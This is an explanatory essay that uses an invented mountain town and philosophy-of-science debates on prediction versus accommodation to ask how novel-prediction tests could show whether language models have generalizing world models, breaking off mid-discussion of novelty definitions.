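# Novel prediction as a test of whether language models have generalizing world models

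## What the test asks of a language model

In a test of novel prediction, an examiner asks a language model questions whose answers it could not have taken from its training text. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer many questions correctly, but researchers disagree about whether they do this by reproducing stored text, by following patterns in which words tend to appear together, or by working from an internal model of the subject. Philosophers of science have similarly argued since at least the nineteenth century about whether a theory earns more support by predicting something new than by fitting facts that were used to build it.

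Suppose that an invented town, Dunmarrow, stands 1,000 metres above Kessry, the nearest port, and 90 kilometres from it by road. Both towns get their salt and fish through the port. A tonne of salt costs 60 crowns on the quay, and carters charge one crown to move a tonne one kilometre. Three computer systems receive these facts and then answer questions about Dunmarrow. The first has a stored list of answers copied from a quiz that many people have already taken. The second picks the answer that most often appears with the question's words in ordinary writing ("mountain" with "cold", "port" with "cheap fish"). The third has a few rules: air cools by about 6.5 °C for every 1,000 metres of height, and goods cost their price at the source plus transport.

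| Question | Stored list | Word associations | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the quiz:* Which town is colder? | Dunmarrow | Dunmarrow | Dunmarrow |
| *On the quiz:* Where is fish cheaper? | Kessry | Kessry | Kessry |
| *On the quiz:* Where is salt dearer? | Dunmarrow | Dunmarrow | Dunmarrow |
| *New:* A shorter road cuts the ninety kilometres to thirty. What happens to the price of salt in Dunmarrow? | no entry | it falls | it falls, from 150 crowns to 90 |
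| *New:* The port's supply of salt ends, miners find salt under Dunmarrow, and Kessry now buys it there. Where is salt dearer? | no entry | Dunmarrow | Kessry |
| *New:* Suppose air grew warmer with height. Which town is colder? | no entry | Dunmarrow | Kessry |

All three systems score three out of three on the quiz, so an examiner who sees only the marks cannot tell them apart. The new questions separate them, but unevenly. The list fails the question about the road, but that question barely distinguishes the other two systems, because new roads and falling prices also go together in ordinary writing. To separate those two, the examiner would have to ask for the figure. The questions about the mine and the warm mountain are better tests because the usual associations lead to the wrong town. But if the quiz had included the question about the mine, the list would have answered that correctly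 too. Whether a question is new therefore depends on what went into the system, and even a new question is a weak test if a common association gives the right answer.

### How a language model learns, and from what

The Dunmarrow example stipulates what each system contains. Nobody knows this about a real language model, and we can't infer it from how developers train the model.

A language model is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that together turn an input into an output. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to __", where a trained model would put most of the probability on "be". During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that really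 came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The usual measure of error for one token is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{all the tokens before it}).$$

The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "be" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave "be" only 0.01, in which case the correction is larger. The algorithm repeats this over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. To write an answer, the model produces a token, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text.

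This first stage, pretraining, produces a network that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on responses that people have ranked.

Neither stage specifies how the weights should produce the right token. Storing a passage lowers the loss on that passage. Learning common associations lowers it a little on much more text. Learning a rule about transport costs would lower it wherever people write about prices in remote towns. Millière and Buckner warn against the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing more than predict tokens. This inference confuses the objective that shaped the system with a full account of what the system does. Inferring from low error that the system understands the subject is no better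 justified.

The training data are everything the model learned from, and outsiders see little of them. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its developer Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, and gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, no text entered the training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a documentation page for an earlier model, lists a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately. The two can differ because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contain relatively little text about the last months before the cutoff. For Claude Fable 5 both dates are January 2026, more than four months before the model's release on 9 June. Its successors in Anthropic's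 current range, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a cutoff of June 2026. Anything first made public after that date should be outside their training data, which is why cutoffs interest people who design tests.

### Memorization, association and a structured world model

The three systems in the example correspond to three explanations of a correct answer. Memorization is reproducing a stored answer or a close paraphrase of it. Association is answering based on which words and topics tend to occur together, without representing how the things described are related. A structured world model is an internal representation of a domain's entities, properties and rules that supports correct answers to new kinds of questions.

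In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed "Blockhead", that holds intelligent conversations purely by memorization, looking up each remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner reject a literal comparison with language models. Models do store some passages word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Memorization therefore can't explain everything models write, but it could still explain a particular answer, or most of the answers on a particular exam.

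A more careful sceptic says that the models interpolate, doing well on cases similar enough to their training examples and badly on cases with little or no support in the training data, where they would have to extrapolate. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, from September 2025, describes a version of this view in which models learn "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that each fit some situations and may contradict one another. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell sets out an opposing argument from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He argues that text is a projection of the world, so a network that gets good enough at predicting text ends up learning about the world that produced it. Mitchell also recounts a 2022 survey in which language-technology researchers split almost evenly on whether a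 model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Association and structure are harder to separate than the Dunmarrow example suggests. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough model of parts of the world, including geography. If writers often mention Dunmarrow and Kessry together, the counts will place the two towns close to each other, and a system could answer some questions about distance from the counts alone. But it could not use them to predict the price of salt after a new road opens.

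In a ranking that Mitchell summarizes, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas sorts models by the questions they can be used to answer. The lowest is a look-up table, which covers a fixed set of queries. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows both. Only a simulator with the forces built in can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier. Asking whether a language model has a world model is therefore too coarse. It might have something like a map of a subject and fail every question that needs a simulator, so a tester has to decide which kind of model the claim is about. Formal definitions are meant to make these distinctions exact.

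The term "world model" is also commonly used for systems that engineers build as simulators, which are not the subject here. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that help robots plan by forecasting the results of their actions. Google DeepMind uses it for *Genie 4*, which turns a text or image prompt into a photorealistic scene that a user can explore in real time. The open question about these systems is how good they are as simulators. Nobody deliberately built a simulator into a language model, so the question there is whether training on text produced anything like one inside the network.

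### Two senses of "prediction"

In machine learning, a prediction is any output, right or wrong. A model that completes "To be or not to" with "be" has made a prediction, even though the line must have occurred many thousands of times in its training data.

Philosophers of science use "prediction" more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers used it to mean an empirical consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed. If someone had already verified the consequence, it was an accommodation. Later writers put more emphasis on whether the theorist had used a fact to build the theory than on whether anyone already knew it. In this sense, a prediction is a correct consequence that a theory or model was not built to yield, even if the fact was long known, and an accommodation is a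 fit to data used to build it. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more when it is predicted than when it is accommodated.

For a language model, training takes the place of theory-building. An engineer would call the completed line from *Hamlet* a prediction, but a philosopher would call it an accommodation because the line was in the training data. Both would call a correct answer about salt in Kessry after the mine opens a prediction, provided that the training data didn't already reveal it. Novel-prediction tests require prediction in the philosopher's sense.

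### Why benchmark scores leave the question open

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Most benchmarks are or become public, and training data come from the web, so the questions and answers can end up in the training data through copies, discussions and worked solutions. Researchers call this contamination.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms of contamination. In test data contamination, the test questions or near-copies of them appear in the training data, so the model can pass by recall alone. In task contamination, the model has seen many other questions of the same type. Someone who has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, while someone who has seen 10,000 can complete the next one from habit. Task contamination is harder to judge because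 a model could also plausibly learn the rule from 10,000 worked examples. Heavy practice therefore does not show that the rule is missing, but a high score no longer shows whether the model has learned the rule or is answering from habit.

Contamination is hard to detect after the fact. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, cites a systematic review of 55 studies, which found no detection method consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training. The paper concludes that many high scores may be uncontaminated, but that an outsider can rarely establish this for a given score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes current scores as a mixture of memorized material, generalization close to the training examples, and reliance on surface patterns. That mixture does not include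 a structured world model, but scores on familiar questions are poor evidence of whether a language model has one, as the Dunmarrow quiz showed.

Low scores can also be misleading. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, its underlying ability. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to language models in both directions. A model can be right for the wrong reasons, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, as the rule-based system would if it represented carriage correctly but made a mistake in the subtraction.

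Novel prediction matters mainly because people ask questions that a list of familiar answers doesn't cover. Dunmarrow's council would consult a system about a road that nobody has built yet, and the three systems would give advice of very different worth despite their identical marks on the quiz. Mitchell describes a network for classifying photographs of skin lesions that had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of malignancy, because rulers appeared more often beside the malignant lesions in its training photographs. This shortcut works on similar photographs but fails in a clinic that uses rulers differently, and the original accuracy figure would not show this. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan makes the same point about science, saying that whether the models have coherent world models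 is very important for anyone who wants to make new discoveries with them.

Researchers have three main ways of putting a model in an unfamiliar situation. They can leave a particular town, person or substance out of the data that the model (or a tool for reading its internal states) learns from, and then ask about it. They can change a real property or law, as with the air that warms with height, and see whether the model works out the consequences. Or they can ask the model about findings that scientists made after its training ended.

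## Why a successful prediction may count for more than a fit to known data

All three methods assume that a correct answer to a new question is better evidence than a correct answer to an old one. Most philosophers who defend this assumption today defend only a qualified version, and the qualification is important for language models.

Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, introduce the dispute with three scientists. The first predicts a result from her theory, runs the experiment and is right. The second gathers evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third runs the experiment in secret, adjusts her theory to fit the result, and then predicts that the experiment will come out that way, which it does. Most people feel that the third scientist has cheated. Yet her theory and evidence could be the same as the first scientist's. If support depends only on the theory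 and the evidence, the two theories are then equally well supported, and the third scientist lied only about the order of events. A developer who reports a model's score on an exam from its training data is much like the third scientist, except that the developer may not know the model was trained on the exam.

### From Whewell to Popper

Early critics of theories about unobservable things objected that a theorist could always adjust such a theory until it fitted the known facts. John Herschel and William Whewell answered that some of these theories also predicted facts that nobody had yet observed. Whewell thought that a theory that predicted a surprising result could not have done so by luck and must therefore be true. But John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to make much of them,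 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why people believed in it, an explanation that opponents of predictivism still use.

Karl Popper valued prediction for a different reason. He thought that followers of Marx and Freud could adjust their theories after the event to explain anything that happened, whereas Einstein's theory of relativity ruled out some observations in advance and could therefore have failed. He held that scientists should keep, for the time being, theories that could fail such tests but pass them. He did not think that passing made a theory more probable, because he thought no evidence could do that.

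Strong predictivism is the view that prediction is better than accommodation in itself. Weak predictivism is the view that prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory credible, so a judge who could observe it directly would no longer care who had predicted what. Separately, global predictivists think prediction is always better, while local predictivists think it is better only in some circumstances. Even opponents tend to accept the weak view, which the philosopher Roger White has called uncontroversial, but they disagree about what prediction is a sign of.

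### Ninety-nine tosses of a coin

The best-known answer is that a successful prediction is evidence of a reliable method. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argues for this with an imaginary experiment. A subject records the results of 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, which look random, and then predicts that toss 100 will be heads. In another version, she writes down a random-looking sequence of 100 results before the first toss. The first 99 tosses then match her sequence, which has heads for toss 100.

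The reciter and the forecaster made the same claim about the same 100 tosses, and the same 99 results support it. But the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the last toss at about one half for the reciter and nearly one for the forecaster.

Some numbers show why. Suppose that there is one chance in a million that a forecaster has a perfectly reliable way of foretelling tosses, and that otherwise she is guessing. With a reliable method she is certain to get 99 tosses right. By guessing she would manage it with probability (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. After 99 correct calls, the odds that she was only guessing are therefore

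$$\frac{P(\text{guessing} \mid 99 \text{ correct})}{P(\text{reliable} \mid 99 \text{ correct})} \approx \frac{(1/2)^{99}}{10^{-6}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-24}.$$

The odds that she has no reliable method are 1.6 in 10²⁴, so the low starting probability that she has one hardly matters. Twenty correct calls are enough to bring the odds to about even, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and the chance that she calls the next toss correctly is then about three in four.

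The reciter would have read out the 99 results correctly whether or not he had a reliable way to predict tosses. The odds therefore stay at a million to one against his having one, and the probability that he is right about toss 100 stays at 0.5000005.

Maher's argument is Bayesian, which means that it treats degrees of confidence as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Several philosophers had thought that this way of reasoning left no room for predictivism, because the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence depends only on the hypothesis and the evidence. Maher replies that the way in which somebody arrived at the hypothesis is itself evidence. Let *E* be the evidence, *M_H* the fact that a certain method produced hypothesis *H*, and *O* the fact that the method had *E* to work from. Predictivism is then the claim that

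$$P(H \mid M_H, E, \text{not } O) > P(H \mid M_H, E, O).$$

Maher proves this from a set of assumptions that he thinks normally hold in science. One of them, that a method is either perfect or no better than chance, only simplifies the mathematics, and he later showed that he could drop it. Others are essential. For example, if we already know that a forecaster has a perfect method or that she is guessing, her 99 correct calls cannot change our view of her method, so it makes no difference whether she predicted or recited. Reciting can even count for more than predicting. Maher imagines an experimenter who tosses the coin in advance and runs the reciting version only if toss 100 came up heads. Anyone who knew this would trust the reciter and distrust the forecaster.

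Marc Lange replied in 2001 by changing one detail of Maher's coin-toss example. Suppose that the 99 results alternate strictly between tails and heads, and that both subjects expect the alternation to continue. We now trust the reciter about toss 100 nearly as much as we trust the forecaster, even though only the forecaster predicted the first 99 results. Lange concludes that prediction itself did not make the difference in the original case.

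Lange attributes the difference to whether the sequence is an arbitrary conjunction, Nelson Goodman's term for a set of claims in which establishing one gives no credibility to the rest. "The Sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number" is an arbitrary conjunction, because detecting helium in the Sun gives us no reason to believe that 17 is prime. A random-looking run of results copied from past tosses is probably one too. The forecaster's success suggests that something connects her 100 calls, even though we cannot see what. When the results alternate, anybody can see the connection, so the forecaster's success adds little.

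A memorized list is this kind of arbitrary conjunction. The stored list for Dunmarrow has separate entries for cold, fish and salt. An examiner who finds the entry on fish correct has learned nothing about the price of salt, except perhaps that whoever copied the list was careful, which doesn't help with questions the list doesn't cover. The rule that goods cost their price at the source plus transport does connect its consequences, so if it gives the right price for salt in Dunmarrow, we have some reason to trust it about fish, and about towns that were never on the quiz.

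John Worrall thinks that Maher and Lange both end up close to the account of prediction he has defended since the 1970s. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2014), he argues that Maher never identifies a scientifically important way in which the order of theory and evidence matters. In Worrall's view, how a result supports a theory depends on whether it follows from the theory's core or the theorist needed it to fill in a detail that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits, but the pattern then supports that wavelength only for someone who already has reason to accept the wave theory.

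### Aiming, fudging and overfitting

White argues that when a theory entails a known result, we need to explain why the theorist picked a theory with that consequence. The entailment itself is a fact of logic, so it doesn't depend on the theory's history. This corrects a common argument, which says that if the theorist built her theory to fit the result, that explains the fit, and that otherwise only the theory's truth could explain it. White considers two explanations of the theorist's choice. She may have designed the theory to fit, or her way of choosing theories may be reliably aimed at the truth, as a good archer's shots are aimed at the target. Her success is evidence of good aim unless she designed the fit, just as an arrow in the bullseye is evidence of skill unless the archer painted the target afterwards.

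White reaches a stronger conclusion than Maher. He argues that even a fully informed scientist does not know exactly how reliable her instruments and standards of evidence are, so she could still learn something from a successful prediction. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) adapts White's distinction between prediction and accommodation to trained models, partly because people on both sides of the dispute over predictivism can accept the distinction.

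Peter Lipton argues that a scientist who knows what answer her theory has to give has a motive to force the theory to give it, and may make the theory less coherent by doing so. For example, chemists once held that burning substances release a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A scientist who does not yet know the answer cannot force her theory towards it. Lipton adds that scientists judge coherence imperfectly, especially in their own work, so even when colleagues can check a theory for fudging, it remains useful to know whether the theorist had the data in front of her. The algorithm that trains a language model has no motives, but it does adjust the model's weights in whatever direction reduces the error on known text, and the coherence of the result is much harder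 to examine than that of a written theory.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a statistical version of this worry. Measurements contain errors, so even a true theory will not fit them perfectly. If another theory fits them better than the true one does, it has also fitted the errors, which is called overfitting.

Suppose a clerk notes the price of salt in ten towns at different distances from Kessry, and haggling puts each figure a few crowns above or below the usual price. A straight line with two adjustable numbers, the price on the quay and the charge per kilometre, passes close to all ten points. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, but it may swing wildly between them, so it is a poor way to predict the price in an eleventh town.

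The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to put a figure on this trade-off. For a model *M* with *k* adjustable numbers, whose best-fitting version is *L(M)*,

$$\text{estimated predictive accuracy of } M = \ln P(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k.$$

The ten-number curve fits perfectly, and its first term is some number *c*. If the clerk knows roughly how large the errors are, the line's first term will typically be about 4 lower. The curve then scores *c* − 10, and the line scores about *c* − 4 − 2, or *c* − 6. So although the line fits the ten towns worse, we should expect it to predict the next town better.

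Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of a data set and then accurately predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator has all the data from the start and builds a theory to fit them. Whether we should trust Penny's theory more depends on what else we know. If both have arrived at the same theory, Penny's success gives us no reason to prefer hers. The same is true if their theories differ but we can calculate an Akaike score for each, because the scores already account for the risk of overfitting. But if we don't know what the theories are, or how Penny and Annie built them, we have reason to trust Penny's more, because her accurate predictions are evidence that she did not overfit and we have no such evidence about Annie.

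Language models mostly resemble this last case. Developers can count a model's weights, but the count is a poor guide to how well the model will do on new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses how a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still generalize well, which is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalize better. So an examiner cannot determine whether a language model has overfitted by counting its billions of weights or applying Akaike's formula. Testing the model on fresh questions is the more direct check.

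### The case against prediction

Keynes thought that predictivists had confused when a hypothesis was proposed with why it was proposed. When a scientist proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data, she usually has some other reason for it, such as an established theory. When she proposes it because it fits the data, the fit may be her only reason. The predicted hypothesis is then better supported because of the other reason, not because it came first. If it was a mere guess, Keynes argued, the lucky fact that it came before the data adds nothing to its support.

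Colin Howson put this argument in terms of probabilities. Suppose two explanations of the price of salt in Dunmarrow each start with a probability of 20 percent. According to one, carriage alone sets the price, which must be 150 crowns. According to the other, a guild sets it at one of ten equally likely levels, including 150. When the price turns out to be 150, supporters of the guild explanation add that the guild chose 150, and both explanations then entail the right price. But the guild explanation with that addition had a starting probability of only 2 percent. The observation multiplies its probability and that of the carriage explanation by the same factor, so the explanation that predicted the price is still ten times as probable as the other, just as it was before the price was known.

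This argument is effective against strong predictivism. It is less effective against the weak version because the argument assumes that the judge knows the starting probabilities. A judge who does not know them may still learn something from who predicted what.

Howson also argued against the extreme claim that a theory gets no support at all from data used to build it. The philosopher Ronald Giere had argued that such data never had a chance of refuting the theory. In Howson's counterexample, someone draws a ticket 1,000 times from an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportion, replacing it each time, and gets 620 black ones. She then proposes that between 59 and 65 percent of the tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though she built it entirely from them. Douglas and Magnus retell a simpler example from Hitchcock and Sober, in which a woman measures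 her desk as 150 centimetres wide and concludes that its width is between 149 and 151 centimetres. Her conclusion would be no more credible if she had guessed it before measuring.

Accommodation is good evidence in these examples because we understand how the data lead to the conclusion. We know that the draws are independent and that only one number is missing. An examiner who understood a language model this well could learn a great deal from its fit to the training data. Usually nobody does, so we can't conclude from the urn example that a model's score on familiar questions is good evidence too.

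Robin Collins, in "Against the Epistemic Value of Prediction" (1994), also rejects strong predictivism, but concedes that learning that a theory predicted its data can tell us something about the theory's structure. Syrjänen concedes less in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (2022). He accepts that overfitting and fudging are real problems, but argues that novel prediction has problems of its own, and that where it does have an advantage, more accommodated data can often make up the difference. Scientists also compete to make successful predictions, over long periods and with many attempts, so he expects some successes to have little to do with truth. In the coin example, if a million people each guess 20 tosses, on average about one of them will get all 20 right, and we are likely to hear about that one. Researchers also run many tests on many models, so a single striking success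 picked out afterwards is weaker evidence than it looks.

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodation has an advantage because the data are less likely to be fraudulent. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a reason to find it. One who collects data before forming a hypothesis has no prediction to make the data match, and can always change the hypothesis instead. Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance implied a ratio of three yellow peas to one green, and he reported 3.01 to 1. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that somebody, probably an assistant, had falsified most of the data to match Mendel's expectations. Scientists can also bias their results without meaning to. More than 40 French scientists reported seeing the effects of "N-rays", a form of radiation that does not exist, after another French scientist,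 René Blondlot, announced its discovery in 1903.

Dellsén uses a rule for updating on uncertain data. If *D* is the claim that the data are accurate, the new probability of a hypothesis *H* is

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid D)\,P_{\text{new}}(D) + P(H \mid \text{not } D)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not } D).$$

Suppose that *H* has a probability of 80 percent if the data are accurate and 30 percent if they are not. Someone who is 98 percent sure that the data are accurate should give *H* a probability of 79 percent, and someone who is only 90 percent sure should give it 75 percent. The advantage of accommodation almost disappears for a person who collected the data herself.

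Dellsén allows that prediction can be a sign of a reliable method. Both advantages can exist at once, and he sees no general way to tell which is larger. In a test of a language model, his argument applies to whoever writes the questions and marks the answers. If that person hopes the model will pass, an impressive result is a reason to check the marking as well as the training data.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

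Predictivists' favourite historical example is the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev published a table of the 62 elements then known, arranged by atomic weight so that similar properties recurred at intervals. He claimed that gaps in the pattern belonged to undiscovered elements, and he described three of these in detail. He predicted that one, which he called eka-aluminium, would have an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre. Within a few years Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium, which has an atomic weight of 69.7 and a density of 5.9. Lars Nilson then found scandium, which matched another of the descriptions. The Royal Society awarded Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, four years before Clemens Winkler discovered the third element, germanium.

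Maher thinks that only predictivism can explain how chemists reacted. They were sceptical in 1871, when 62 elements supported the table, and far more confident once 64 did. Two more elements could not have made so much difference just by adding to the total. According to Maher, chemists had changed their opinion of Mendeleev's method. They had seen many people look for numerical patterns among the elements, with little success. When John Newlands presented a "Law of Octaves" to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. The discovery of gallium and scandium was evidence that Mendeleev's method of finding patterns worked.

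Historians and philosophers disagree about whether Mendeleev's predictions helped win acceptance for his periodic table. Stephen Brush studied several other episodes, including the reception of general relativity and the revival of the big bang theory, and found that scientists had given no special weight to a result because it was new. But in 1996 he argued that Mendeleev's predictions did help. Eric Scerri and Worrall disputed this in 2001, arguing from a detailed study of the period that newness in time had played no important role. They held that the case fits Worrall's account, in which a long-known fact can count as much as a new one if the theorist did not need it to build the theory. Douglas and Magnus consider the question unsettled. Mendeleev offered both striking predictions and an elegant arrangement of known facts, and it is hard to tell from the record which persuaded people.

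In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Schindler asked 492 scientists and 86 philosophers of science what they considered better evidence for a theory, rather than inferring scientists' attitudes from such episodes. Their answers follow.

| | New phenomena correctly predicted | Both count the same | Known phenomena explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists (214) | 54.7% | 33.6% | 11.7% |
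| Social scientists (278) | 36.4% | 42.5% | 21.1% |
| Philosophers of science (86) | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.8% |

A small majority of natural scientists therefore favour prediction, but most social scientists do not. Schindler suggests that this may be because societies are hard to predict reliably, or that social scientists ought to value prediction more than they do. The survey is limited as evidence about scientific practice, because the participants were volunteers and people may not weigh evidence in their own work as they say they do in a questionnaire. The question also contrasted new phenomena with known ones, not with phenomena used to build the theory. But Schindler thinks the two contrasts are linked in practice, because a theorist cannot have tailored a theory to evidence that nobody had yet, whereas it can be hard to establish whether she used evidence that was already available.

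### When nobody can inspect the method

In most of the arguments that survive these objections, prediction is a sign of something else, such as a reliable method, a connected theory or an absence of overfitting. Douglas and Magnus think it would be a mistake to choose just one, because prediction can be a sign of different things in different situations. The sign is most useful to someone who cannot check for these things directly. Annie's theory is no longer at a disadvantage once we can examine it, and we can trust Lange's reciter if we see the pattern in the tosses ourselves.

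People testing a language model can rarely tell directly whether it has stored a list of answers or learned a rule. They cannot read this from the weights, and outsiders usually cannot search the training text, so even a weak predictivist should prefer new questions to old ones. This preference would no longer be justified if researchers learned to read the model's method directly from the network, and it does not apply if the question was not really new to the model.

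In Maher's coin example, the only alternative to a reliable method is guessing, which is right half the time. A language model might instead rely on word associations, which can be right much more often. Suppose that associations alone would answer nine out of ten questions on some test correctly, and that the errors are independent. A run of 99 correct answers is then only about 34,000 times more probable if the model has a perfect set of rules than if it has only associations. For the coin, the figure was about 6 × 10²⁹. Someone who initially gave the rules one chance in a million would still think associations the better explanation, by about 30 to 1. If the examiner instead chose questions that associations answer correctly only one time in ten, six correct answers in a row would make the odds even.

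## Deciding whether a model's correct answer was predicted or accommodated

These calculations apply only to answers that the model predicted, so an examiner has to know which answers those are. Suppose she asks a language model what a tonne of salt cost in Dunmarrow in 1890, and it correctly answers 150 crowns. Whether this was a prediction depends on the definition of novelty and on where the figure was before she asked. There are at least four possibilities:

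- A local history in the training text gives the price. The text contains no other salt prices from the region.
- Historians have long known the price from a ledger that nobody has digitized. The training text gives the price on the quay, the carters' charge and the length of the road, each in a document about something else.
- An archivist discovers the price after the training cutoff. The training text already gives 1890 salt prices for many nearby places, including villages 88 and 92 kilometres up the same road.
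- An archivist discovers the price after the cutoff, and the training text has only the quay price, the carters' charge and the length of the road.

### Competing definitions of novelty

The older, temporal definition, which Popper and Imre Lakatos used, counts a result as novel if nobody knew it when the theorist built the theory. For a language model, the obvious equivalent of that date is the training cutoff. Dates are easy to check, but this definition counts the archivist's discovery as novel and not the ledger, which is odd because a ledger that nobody digitized cannot have affected the model's weights. *Objectivity in confirmation* (Votsis 2013) makes a similar complaint about science. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit slowly rotates long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, so the temporal definition discounts some of the best-known evidence for the theory.

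In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem that the theorist set out to solve. But his example was that Einstein built his theory without using Mercury's orbit, which is a different condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first condition problem-novelty and the second use-novelty. A language model's answer can also meet one condition without meeting the other. Suppose a developer who wants better scores in economic history buys thousands of worked exercises on old prices. If none of them mentions Dunmarrow, the model's answer about its salt is use-novel but not problem-novel, because it belongs to the problem the developer was working on.

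Worrall asks whether the theorist needed a fact to set a number that her theory leaves open (in his example, the wavelength of sodium light), not whether she happened to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* gives another example, from Howson. Newton's theory can yield Mercury's orbit if the Sun is flattened by the right amount, but astronomers would have to infer that amount from the orbit. Relativity yields the orbit without that adjustment.

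Suppose the examiner's question mentions that salt cost 60 crowns at the port and 100 at an inn 40 kilometres inland. If the model assumes that the price rises steadily with distance, these two figures set both parameters of the line, the price at the port and the increase per kilometre. The fit is no evidence that prices rise steadily, because a straight line fits any two points. A correct answer for the price at 90 kilometres is evidence, because the line could have missed it. Worrall's test is easy to apply to this line, but a language model has billions of parameters and no stated theory, and nobody can say which passage set which weight. To find out whether the model needed a passage, a developer would have to retrain it without that passage.

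Votsis objects that accidents of history still affect Worrall's verdicts. If one scientist uses one group of observations to set a theory's free parameters and predicts a second group, and another scientist does the reverse, they can arrive at the same theory with the same evidence. Yet under Worrall's rules they must disagree about which observations the theory predicted. Worrall replies that each has one real success to report, so the verdicts agree where it matters. The objection is less troubling for an examiner, who cares about a model's history only as evidence of how it gets its answers. If two laboratories trained models on different halves of the salt records and somehow arrived at identical weights, they would have the same model, and each could cite the other's test.

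In 1974, Alan Musgrave defined a novel prediction of a theory as a result that the best rival theory does not also imply. In a test of a language model, the rivals are other explanations of the correct answer, such as that the model averages the prices of nearby places. If the text gives salt prices of 148 crowns in the village before Dunmarrow and 152 in the village after it, averaging produces the correct answer, 150, so the answer is not novel relative to that rival. If the text contains only the local history, averaging would fail, so the answer is novel relative to averaging even though the model could have copied it from that history. The examiner therefore has to consider every plausible rival, including recall.

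Mario Alai combines several of these ideas in *Novel Predictions and the No Miracle Argument* (2013). He calls a result functionally novel if the theorist did not need it to build the theory, it was improbable beforehand, and it is unlike the data she did need. Improbability and unlikeness both come in degrees. If salt prices in the region were spread evenly from 50 to 250 crowns, a guess of 150 would be within five crowns of the true price about one time in 20. The answer "more than at the port" would be right for almost any inland town, so an examiner who accepts it loses most of the novelty.

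| Where the price was | Temporal | Use-novelty | Musgrave (rival: averaging) | Alai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training text | no | no | yes | no |
| In an undigitized ledger | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Discovered after the cutoff, similar prices in the text | yes | yes | no | no |
| Discovered after the cutoff, no similar prices in the text | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A tester who judged only by dates would reject the ledger question and accept the two-villages question, even though the ledger question is the better test.

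### Selection on patterns

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Michele Pizzochero and Emanuele Ratti conclude that most correct outputs of machine-learning models are closer to accommodations than to predictions. For them, the central issue is how much a question must differ from the training data for a correct answer to count as a prediction.

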